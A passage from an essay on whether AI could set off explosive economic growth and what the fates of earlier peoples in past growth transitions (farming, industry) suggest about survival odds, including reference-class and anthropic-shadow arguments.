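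Such a small amount of automation outside software is enough because a loop that almost sustains itself needs only a small boost. This is also a reason to distrust the six-year figure, since a small error in estimating the loops could change whether the model predicts that growth explodes or fades. As with Roodman's curve, infinite output means the model must fail at some point, but growth could still become very fast before then.

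People may also limit AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing while AI still cannot do every task:

maximum research = L · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, a is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited computing multiplies research by at most 100. If σ is 0.3, the limit is about 27. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to both learn new tasks and become cheaper to run. If it only becomes cheaper, human researchers remain the bottleneck, and if it only learns new tasks, there are eventually too few AI researchers to do them.

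### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why AI might not produce growth of 30% a year. They judge five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce natural resources, slow automation, unreliable AI and flawed statistics. They judge the other four very unlikely to prevent it: research becoming too hard, people preferring human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and the laws of physics.

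They calculate that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if every extra unit of output needed as much land as today's, output could grow about 67-fold before land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30% annual growth. A lack of space might therefore cut a fast era short, but it probably wouldn't prevent one.

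Their case against regulation rests partly on history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway. This shows that people can evade such bans, but it is weak evidence that the bans cannot delay growth for decades, since industry took far longer than that to reach most of the world. AI also needs large data centres, which are easier to find than smuggled blueprints.

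Slow automation is a more serious problem. If AI eventually multiplied output by 10,000, but over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay between the first noticeable effects and full automation. They add that automating the last tasks would raise output the most, because until then those tasks limit how much all the others can contribute. So even if machines took over tasks at a constant pace, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast near the end.

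They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything people do, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Even odds are consistent with their view that each objection is weak, because five independent obstacles, each with a 12% chance of preventing explosive growth, would leave a 53% chance that none of them does. But the obstacles are probably not independent, since more capable AI would make most of them easier to overcome.

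### Weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the best-developed case for slow change. They argue that weak links, which are necessary tasks that improve slowly, limit total output however fast other tasks improve. A hospital with instant paperwork, for example, still has to wait for the surgeon. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

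Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this production function:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy does. σ is set at 0.3, which makes every task essential. If machines did an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would be no larger than the output of that last task.

If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

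(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines take over all cognitive work, worth about a third of output. Output rises by only 18%, but the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, which leaves the displaced workers idle. If they were equally productive in the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 78%, still less than one doubling.

Using evidence from American industry, they estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from workers to machines. If machines had kept exactly the tasks they had in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

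They relied on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement heroic. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the lower limit on their annual advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. This doesn't undermine the general idea of weak links, but it makes forecasts based on these figures quite fragile.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of past automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

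| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | about 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | growth eventually approaches 19% | income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

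*Growth of income per person in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.*

Growth speeds up even in a simulation based on past automation, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. But the average income in 2060 is only 13% higher in that simulation than it would have been with constant growth.

One reply is that both simulations base their pace of automation on the past, when nobody had machines that could learn almost any cognitive job. In the first, the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks by 1.7% a year, and at that rate it would take about 41 years to halve. In the second, it shrinks by 4% a year and halves in 17 years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

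In Jones and Tonetti's equations, while the division of income between labour and capital is stable, income per person grows at roughly 0.5% a year plus the rate at which human tasks disappear divided by 0.7. Growth of 30% a year would require the tasks left to people to shrink by about 21% a year, or by half every three and a half years. That is twelve times the rate in their first simulation. Someone who thinks AI will automate tasks this quickly can accept every other part of the weak-links argument and still expect explosive growth.

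The pace of automation would have to continue into the hardest jobs. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep sitting with dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and teaching kindergarten for decades. AI has advanced fastest in work done entirely on a computer, so a halving of office tasks is weak evidence of how long the next halving would take. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them.

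Other economists expect hardly any acceleration in the near future. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Either figure would leave growth well within its normal range. Past growth supports their view, since American growth stayed steady through electrification, cars and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that none of those inventions let firms buy a general substitute for workers. Their objection is reasonable, but it applies only to AI that can do nearly all jobs, and Acemoglu's forecast concerns the next ten years.

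### Whether a transition has begun

AI research has sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research, which is the first part of the feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe.

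World output shows nothing similar. The OECD's December forecasts of just over 3% growth a year are ordinary for recent decades. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation has American income per person growing by about 6% a year in 2030, so growth would have to pick up sharply within a few years to match it.

These two facts are compatible. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive machines in that sector would raise total output by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. Computing capacity was also small in 2023, when Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. A doubling in the pace of AI research could therefore be the start of a transition or a large change in a small industry, and total output would look about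 the same for now in either case.

The division of income between workers and capital might be a better early sign. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share to fall steeply if machines take over all production. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But most of that period was before AI systems could write useful code, so something else must explain much of the rise.

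Decades of ordinary growth would not settle the question either. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or some tasks always need people.

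## What surviving a transition means, and who survived the past ones

Whether people would come through a faster era depends partly on what counts as coming through. At least five things might survive a transition, or fail to:

- the human species
- the descendants of a particular people
- that people's way of life, including its language, work and customs
- its share of the world's wealth and power
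- the individuals alive when the change begins

The same people can survive a transition in one sense but not in another. About 5,800 years ago, a man died at Dragsholm in Denmark and was buried with a farmer's grave goods. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) analyzed his DNA in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* and found that his ancestors were local hunter-gatherers. The hunter-gatherers lived largely on seafood by then, but the chemistry of his bones matches a farmer's diet, so he had apparently joined the farmers who had recently arrived.

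So this man survived the change. The human species also did well, because farming feeds far more people from the same land. His people did badly by every other measure. They had lived in Denmark for more than 4,500 years when farming abruptly replaced their way of life. The newcomers took over the land, cleared forest and built long burial mounds. Allentoft and colleagues found local hunter-gatherer ancestry in only some of the later farmers, and it made up less than about 10% of those farmers' ancestry.

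### The Neanderthals

Several kinds of human lived at the same time for most of the two million years since Hanson's forager era began, and only one is left. The best-known of the others, the Neanderthals, lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, when they disappeared after several thousand years alongside modern humans, who had spread from Africa. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, put Neanderthal ancestry at about 2% in people outside Africa today (1 to 4% in individuals). That share may have been 6 to 10% in the first generations after the two groups mixed, before natural selection removed much of it.

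More than six billion people live outside Africa, and nearly all of them carry some Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthal genes have many more copies now than when Neanderthals were alive. This could count as success if survival means the survival of genes, but the Neanderthals themselves died out about 40,000 years ago.

Researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals vanished. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the explanations into four groups: the ordinary hazards of small populations, changes in the environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. These explanations can overlap. A group can disappear because its members starve or because their children marry into a larger group, but these would have been very different experiences for the people involved.

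New DNA evidence weakens one version of the first explanation. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026). They found no build-up of harmful mutations over time and no sign that close relatives had children together, so the population doesn't seem to have been in genetic decline. They also found no recent modern human ancestry, although modern humans had reached the region by about 47,000 years ago. Perhaps this is because the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans.

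The Neanderthals are a poor example of people who missed a growth transition, because they lost out to other foragers nearly two million years into Hanson's forager era.

### Foragers who met farmers

The spread of farming is a better test because only one side had the new way of making a living. Farmers from what is now western Turkey expanded across Europe at about one kilometre a year. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) report in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* that these farmers replaced 70 to 100% of local ancestry in most places.

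Olalde and colleagues studied an exception, the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, using DNA from 112 people. Forager ancestry stayed at around 50% there for some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. The inhabitants grew crops but kept hunting, gathering and fishing. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men whose Y chromosomes could be classified had types common among the old foragers. But 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages, which pass from mothers to children, came from farmers, so women from farming families probably joined forager communities and may have brought farming skills with them. The marshy land did not suit the farming methods of the time, which probably helped the locals keep it.

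After 2500 BCE a new population, mostly descended from herders of the eastern European steppe, took over the area, and the earlier inhabitants contributed only 13 to 18% of its ancestry. The new population then expanded into Britain and replaced 90 to 100% of the local farmers' ancestry. In Denmark, the first farmers lasted only about a thousand years, or fewer than 50 generations, before steppe descendants almost completely replaced them. Both sides in these later encounters already farmed or herded, so a people that survives one transition can still disappear before the next.

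In North Africa the locals did much better. In *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) found that five people from a Neolithic site in Tunisia had between about 76 and 92% local ancestry. These people had begun to keep sheep, goats and cattle, but there is no sign that they grew crops. The region may have been less suitable for crops, so fewer farmers came. Five skeletons are a small sample, but archaeologists also see more continuity in this region's tools and customs than in Europe's. People in the Baltic also took up farming gradually, with little or no genetic contribution from incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

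LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the spread of farming and adjusted the rate at which European foragers copied their farming neighbours until the results matched the ancestry of 618 ancient people. In the best fit, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, which made farming spread only about 0.5% faster than it would have without copying. If no foragers converted, the same DNA would imply that both partners came from the same group in about 98% of couples.

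If foragers had taken up farming at a slightly higher rate, far more of Europeans' ancestry would have come from them. In the simulations, foragers supplied more than half of later ancestry across most of the map once the rate passed about three conversions per thousand farmers a year. Few farmers live at the leading edge of the advance, so a few converts make up a large part of the population there, and their children lead the next advance.

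Low forager ancestry does not prove that most foragers died early. LaPolice and colleagues start one version of their model with farmers living twenty times as densely as foragers. If one forager joined every twenty farmers and everyone had the same number of children, foragers would supply 1/21 of later ancestry, or about 5%, even if no one died early. Some foragers lived near farmers for a long time. In Iberia, the forager share of ancestry rose from about 9% to 20% after the first mixing, according to *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the Danish foragers disappeared.

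### Tasmania and Japan

Records from the industrial era are clearer. Perhaps 6,000 people lived in Tasmania when the British began settling there in 1803. The settlers turned hunting grounds into sheep runs and sold the wool to British mills. Violence and disease killed most of the Tasmanians within a generation. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where only 47 remained by 1847. Other Tasmanians, mainly women living with seal hunters, survived on nearby islands. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania, roughly 5% of residents, identified as Indigenous. The original languages are gone, though descendants have pieced together a new one from recorded words.

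About 175 years after the settlement had shrunk to 47 people, the Tasmanians have many descendants but have lost most of their old way of life and almost all of their land. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the closest precedent for what he fears AI could bring is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. The conquest of the Americas was deadlier, because diseases such as smallpox and measles killed perhaps 50 to 80% of the inhabitants, but most of those deaths came before industrialization.

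Japan's experience was almost the opposite. Maddison estimates that its average income in 1870 was less than a quarter of Britain's. Japanese firms bought spinning machines from Lancashire and hired foreign engineers, and by the mid-1930s Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain. By 1992 its average income was higher too. Philip Trammell says poorer countries catch up mainly by importing machines and know-how, which quickly make their underused workers more productive. He adds that this would no longer work if machines did everything.

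Japan in 1870 had more than 30 million people, a government able to tax and defend them, and many literate workers. The Tasmanians had no state, no metal tools and almost no time to adapt. Copying helped only people who still controlled their own territory when they began.

### Did each transition share its gains more equally?

Hanson thinks the pioneers of each new growth mode gained less than the pioneers of the one before. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 blog post, he notes that at some points in the past the ancestors of everyone now alive numbered a few thousand, and that later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. He estimated that invading farmers supplied only 20 to 50% of later populations in Europe, Africa and Bali. For industry, he calculated that Western Europeans had multiplied their share of the world's descendants by a factor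 of less than 2.5.

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three reasons for the trend:

- A doubling of the economy now takes fewer human generations, so the pioneers have less time to outbreed everyone else.
- People who cannot learn from one another can spread a new method only by displacing others. As communication improves, the others can copy it.
- Groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace each other than groups that don't. Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, but Western Europe gained a lot relative to outsiders.

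Some arithmetic makes the first reason clearer. If a generation lasts 25 years, one doubling took about 9,000 generations in the forager era and 36 in the farming era, and takes less than one today. Suppose pioneers keep their lead for one doubling and raise 1% more surviving children per generation than other people. Relative to everyone else's, their numbers grow by 1% over one generation and 43% over 36, and over 9,000 generations they replace everyone else completely. Hanson concedes that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts, which could change.

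Ancient DNA has overturned Hanson's figure for European farming. Whole genomes indicate 70 to 100% replacement of foragers by farmers in most of Europe, although early studies of mitochondrial DNA had supported his view that many foragers became farmers. Few foragers there took up farming, and their fate was much closer to the Neanderthals' than Hanson believed.

His estimate for industry holds up better, though it contains an arithmetic error. He started from Western Europe's 18% of world population in 1500 and assumed that at most half of people today descend from those Europeans. Going from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8, but he gave 2.5. But half is a very generous limit, since nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in Asia and Africa, and few of them have much Western European ancestry. Even if everyone else were entirely Western European by descent, their share would have grown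 by only about a quarter.

| Change | Place | What remained of the earlier people |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of modern humans | Outside Africa | About 2% of ancestry |
| Farming | Denmark | Less than about 10% of ancestry, and only in some people |
| Farming | Rhine and Meuse wetlands | About 50% of ancestry |
| Farming | A site in Tunisia | About 76 to 92% of ancestry |
| Industry | Tasmania | About 5% of residents identify as Indigenous |
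| Industry | Japan | Nearly all ancestry |

*How much of the earlier population remained in six cases.*

Hanson's order may still be right for the world as a whole, but survival varied about as much within each transition as between transitions. People facing the arrival of farming or industry could have judged their chances better by knowing whether the newcomers wanted their land than by knowing which transition it was.

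The trend also depends on counting descendants. One of Hanson's readers objected that power matters more than genes, and Hanson noted that Western Europeans gained more in output than in numbers. In Maddison's estimates, Western Europe and the countries its emigrants came to dominate, such as the United States and Australia, went from less than a fifth of world output in 1500 to more than half in 1950. Their share has since fallen as other countries have caught up, but this happened too late for someone born in India in 1850 to see it. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson treats inequality within an era as a separate question, so a transition that left most peoples alive could still begin a very unequal era.

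The evidence suggests that copying protects a population. Japan copied and prospered, and the simulations of farming suggest that even a little more copying would have left Europe's foragers with far more descendants. Economic interdependence is less reliable, because it protects people only as long as others need their work. World trade made Tasmania's grassland valuable to British mill owners, who did not need the Tasmanians' work.

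### The working horse

Horses were once essential to the industrial economy. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, more than a century after the first factories opened. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still carted goods to and from the stations, ploughed fields and pulled barges. Then lorries and tractors began to do those jobs, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses remained. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960, so their number halved roughly every 13 or 14 years.

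Clark explains this in terms of wages. There was always some price at which a horse would have been worth hiring, but it fell below the cost of the horse's feed. Owners then bred fewer foals and sent many of the older animals to slaughter. The species survived, and the United States still has more than six million horses, mostly for riding and sport, but almost no working horses remain. Demand for horses had risen for a century during industrialization, so extrapolating from that trend would not have predicted the decline.

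Horses had only their strength to offer, so once engines were cheaper, there was no other work for them. Britain's hand-loom weavers also lost their work to machines. Their number fell from about 240,000 around 1830 to fewer than 10,000 by 1860, and many suffered badly, but their children could become mechanics, clerks or miners. People also decide for themselves how many children to have, whereas owners controlled how horses bred.

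Horses also owned nothing, whereas a person with land or shares can live on the income even if nobody will pay for their work. The horse comparison therefore fits best for people who have only their labour to sell, if machines could do every job they might move to. But ownership protects people only as long as others respect it. The Tasmanians had lived on their land for tens of thousands of years, and the settlers' law gave them no title to it.

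### Humanity and any one population

Even without a transition, most family lines come to an end. Hanson calls this a natural genocide effect, in which chance differences in success eventually eliminate most lineages, and he argues that faster growth weakens it. A standard calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose each woman has slightly more than one daughter on average who goes on to have children, with the number varying at random. If the average is 1 + e, where e is small, the chance that her line of daughters never dies out is about

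2e

In Hanson's farming era, the population doubled every 909 years, so e is about 0.019 and a line of daughters has roughly a one in 26 chance of surviving. At the forager rate of one doubling every 224,000 years, the chance is about one in 6,500. Most people whose line of daughters ends still have descendants through sons. A large group is also much safer than one family because it has many lines. But the calculation assumes that families fail independently, and an epidemic or an invasion can end all the lines in a group together.

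Humanity as a whole is far harder to eliminate than a single group, because other groups can grow while one disappears. The world's population almost quadrupled between 1500 and 1900, and Japan had about 44 million people by 1900. But the Taíno, the people of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, had almost ceased to exist as a separate people within about sixty years of Columbus's arrival.

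## What past survival is evidence for

Humanity has survived every growth transition so far, though many peoples have not. How much confidence this justifies depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Counting the transitions humanity has been through, the years it has lasted, or the civilisations that have risen and fallen gives very different estimates of the chance of survival.

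### Three transitions out of three

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a probability from a short run of cases. Under his rule of succession, after s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

According to Hanson, our ancestors have been through three great jumps in growth, into foraging, farming and industry. They survived all three, which gives a 4/5 chance of surviving the next transition.

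The rule assumes that, before any trials, every survival probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving three times in a row is p³, so a perfect record shifts weight towards high values of p. The new average is

∫p⁴ dp / ∫p³ dp = (1/5) / (1/4) = 4/5

Much of this answer comes from the starting assumption, since the rule gives 1/2 with no cases at all. Even after three survivals, there is a 5% chance that the true survival probability is below 47%. The record would also hardly affect someone who already had a firm opinion. If their initial confidence were equivalent to having seen 99 survivals in 100 trials, three more survivals would raise it from 99% to 99.03%.

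The other difficulty is deciding what to count. If 1,000 peoples go through three transitions, with an even chance of surviving each one, about 500 will survive the first, 250 the second and 125 the third. Each of those 125 has survived every transition so far, so Laplace's rule gives it a 4/5 chance of surviving the next. If the true chance had been 90%, about 729 peoples would be left, and the rule would give them the same answer.

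This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors are there to observe the evidence. A historian with the full list would avoid it by counting all 1,750 encounters with a transition, 875 of which ended in survival. The rule would then give her the correct answer, 50%.

Nobody has the full list for the real transitions, but a few cases show how much the answer can change. Suppose we count a people as surviving if its members supply at least about half of the later population's ancestry. By that standard, the foragers of the Rhine and Meuse wetlands, the foragers at one site in Tunisia and the Japanese survived, while the foragers of Denmark and the Tasmanians did not. With three survivals in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/7, or 57%, chance of survival.

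These five peoples are not a random sample. Most of Europe's foragers fared far worse than those of the Rhine and Meuse, so a complete list of European forager peoples would give a much lower figure. If 10 out of 100 had survived, for example, the rule would give 11%. Because all of these peoples met similar farmers with similar crops and animals, the hundred cases would be closer to one large trial than to a hundred separate ones, and so weaker evidence than they seem.

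So the estimated chance that "we" will survive is 4/5 if "we" means the species, and the lower figures apply if it means a single people within it.

### Two hundred thousand years

Our species' survival record is much longer if we count years instead of transitions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this record to calculate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. The method doesn't require a list of dangers, because a species that has lasted a long time has survived every natural hazard it met, including any that nobody has discovered.

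If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, humanity would have had a 14% chance of lasting this long, so its survival would not be especially surprising.

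Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible extinction rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which we would almost certainly have survived until now. Their modest upper limit is the rate that makes our survival a tenth as likely as at the baseline, and their cautious upper limit is the rate that makes it a millionth as likely.

| Record of survival | Modest limit | Cautious limit |
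|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, from older fossils in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, from the first members of the human genus | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

*Upper limits on the yearly chance of natural extinction.*

Even the first modest limit implies a risk of only about 0.1% per century. But these limits are not probabilities, so someone with strong reasons to expect a high extinction rate could still believe in one after seeing this record.

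Other evidence is consistent with the limits. The highest estimate cited for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, well below the modest limit for *Homo sapiens*. The typical species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Very large volcanic eruptions are a possible exception, since one estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, almost as frequent as the cautious limit and more frequent than the modest one. But most of these eruptions probably come nowhere near killing everyone, because communities in southern Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

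The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the period, so surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is not evidence about the risk from nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the cautious limit.

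The Tasmanians also had a long record of survival. If their ancestors had been on the island for 30,000 years, the same method would have given an upper limit of about 1 in 13,000 a year on their chance of being wiped out. That limit would have been reasonable for droughts and other dangers they had already survived. It would not have applied to the arrival of British sheep farmers, because nothing like that was in their record.

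A growth transition creates new dangers because it brings new technology and changes how people live. Humanity's long record of survival implies that natural disasters are unlikely to end humanity during the next transition, particularly if the transition is short, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the risk from the transition itself.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people also systematically underestimate the risk of natural disasters that could have prevented them from existing.

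Their example can be illustrated with a thousand Earth-like planets. Suppose each planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Five hundred planets have no eruption, and of the 500 that do, only 50 remain inhabited. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. An inhabitant who took this fraction as the true rate would estimate the risk at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

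The deadlier the event, the larger the error. If an event always kills everyone, no one will find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They call the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow. "Anthropic" means related to the conditions observers need to exist. They think the shadow affects estimates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Evidence from elsewhere can help, since astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of relying on craters on Earth.

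The argument has also influenced a debate about particle accelerators. Some physicists worried that high-energy collisions might trigger a collapse of empty space that would destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy than accelerators produce for about 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues object that this record is not reassuring, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

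Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because the calculation covers only planets where life survived and leaves out that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. To show the difference this makes, the table below adds a second group of safer planets. It follows a million planets of each type through eleven periods, with life again having a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

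| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption in each period | 1 in 2 | 1 in 11 |
| Planets still inhabited after eleven periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Inhabited planets with exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |
| Share of inhabited planets with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

*How a million planets of each type fare.*

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find exactly one eruption in the past eleven periods. Their planet is about 72 times more likely to be one of the safer ones than a dangerous one, because so few dangerous planets still have inhabitants. This is true even though the record is more common among survivors on dangerous planets (39%) than among those on safer ones (10%). The record is therefore good evidence that the true rate is close to one eruption in eleven periods.

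The 10% survival rate doesn't affect that comparison. A planet with one eruption has the same chance of surviving whatever its type, so the factor cancels. Thomas makes the same point with a dog that sometimes barks when a tossed coin lands heads. Once you have counted the heads, the dog's silence gives you no more information about whether the coin is fair.

He also imagines an observer on Mars, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can study Earth's history and estimate the risk from the number of eruptions in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference seems to give him no reason to estimate the volcanic risk differently.

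Selection effects are still real. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

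Counting only the peoples who survived past transitions overstates the chance of surviving one. We can reduce this bias by including the peoples who disappeared, many of whom archaeologists and geneticists can find out about. We can't correct estimates for the whole species this way, because there is only one *Homo sapiens*. But its survival is still evidence, and other human species provide a rough check.

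Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried to correct their own limits for the same bias. They supposed that humans must pass some further step, such as inventing writing, before anyone can study the species' past. If the step happens by chance, the correction is small, however long the step usually takes. Suppose it takes a million years on average but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few humans who reached the step would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short past, so our long past is evidence against such a high extinction rate. Even in the worst case of this kind, the modest limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

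The correction is large only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If nobody could study history until the species was 200,000 years old, every species with historians would have a survival record at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary, whether or not the time is fixed. If it takes 200,000 years to produce a historian, then having historians shows that the species survived that long, which is still evidence that extinction is rare.

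Some disagreement remains. Lukas Finnveden objected to Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which shares its title with the paper. Some philosophers think you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Finnveden applied this to two planets where the risk of catastrophe is either 50% or 10%, with both equally likely at first. After surviving one period, an ordinary calculation lowers the chance of the higher risk to 35.7%, while the random-pick method lowers it only to 38.5%, so a slight shadow remains. Finnveden doubts that any significant shadow is real.

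The dispute matters less in practice than it first appears. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by using the dates at which planets form, and concluded that a collapse of empty space happens less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion years. Both figures are reassuring about natural disasters of this kind, but they don't apply to dangers that did not exist until recently.

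### Ten fallen civilisations

Civilisations have a much worse survival record than the human species. In *This Too Shall Pass*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers ten that fell: Rome, the Maya, the Khmer, Han China, Byzantium, Mesopotamia, the Inca, the Aztecs, Egypt and the Indus civilisation. The median decline was more than 80%, and the median time from peak to trough was about 250 years.

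Hanson compares this with the world economy, which grew about twentyfold in the last century. The worst decline he finds in the record is the Black Death, which killed about 16% of the world's people. Someone who extends the world trend will expect growth to continue, rather than the collapse they would expect from the civilisation trend.

Hanson proposes a model that explains both. In it, civilisations appear at random, rise and then fall, but later ones reach greater heights. World output can grow fairly steadily because one region rises while another declines. But the largest civilisation has come to include more and more of the world economy. He thinks trade, travel and communication have now joined nearly everyone into a single civilisation, so when it falls, there will be no separate region to make up the loss. He predicts a big fall within the next few centuries. An 80% fall would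 reduce world population to about 1.6 billion.

In his work on growth modes, Hanson extended the upward trend and expected a jump to much faster growth. Here he considers the fall of civilisations stronger evidence than that trend.

We can't tell from the ten cases how often civilisations fall, because all ten fell. Using Laplace's rule to get an 11 in 12 chance that the next civilisation will fall is like estimating the divorce rate from ten divorced couples. The list includes Han China but not China as a whole, which has recovered from the fall of several dynasties and now has far more people than the Han ever ruled. Hanson replies that human groups have grown ten-million-fold over our history and that groups of every size seem to rise and fall. This is a fair answer to the complaint that ten is a small number, but it doesn't show that a typical fall is as deep as 80%, because a list of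 famous collapses will include the deepest ones.

Some of the cases are also not independent of each other. Hanson counts Rome and Byzantium as two civilisations, although the Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman one and other researchers count them together. Two other cases, the Inca and the Aztecs, fell to the same Spanish conquest within a few years of each other.

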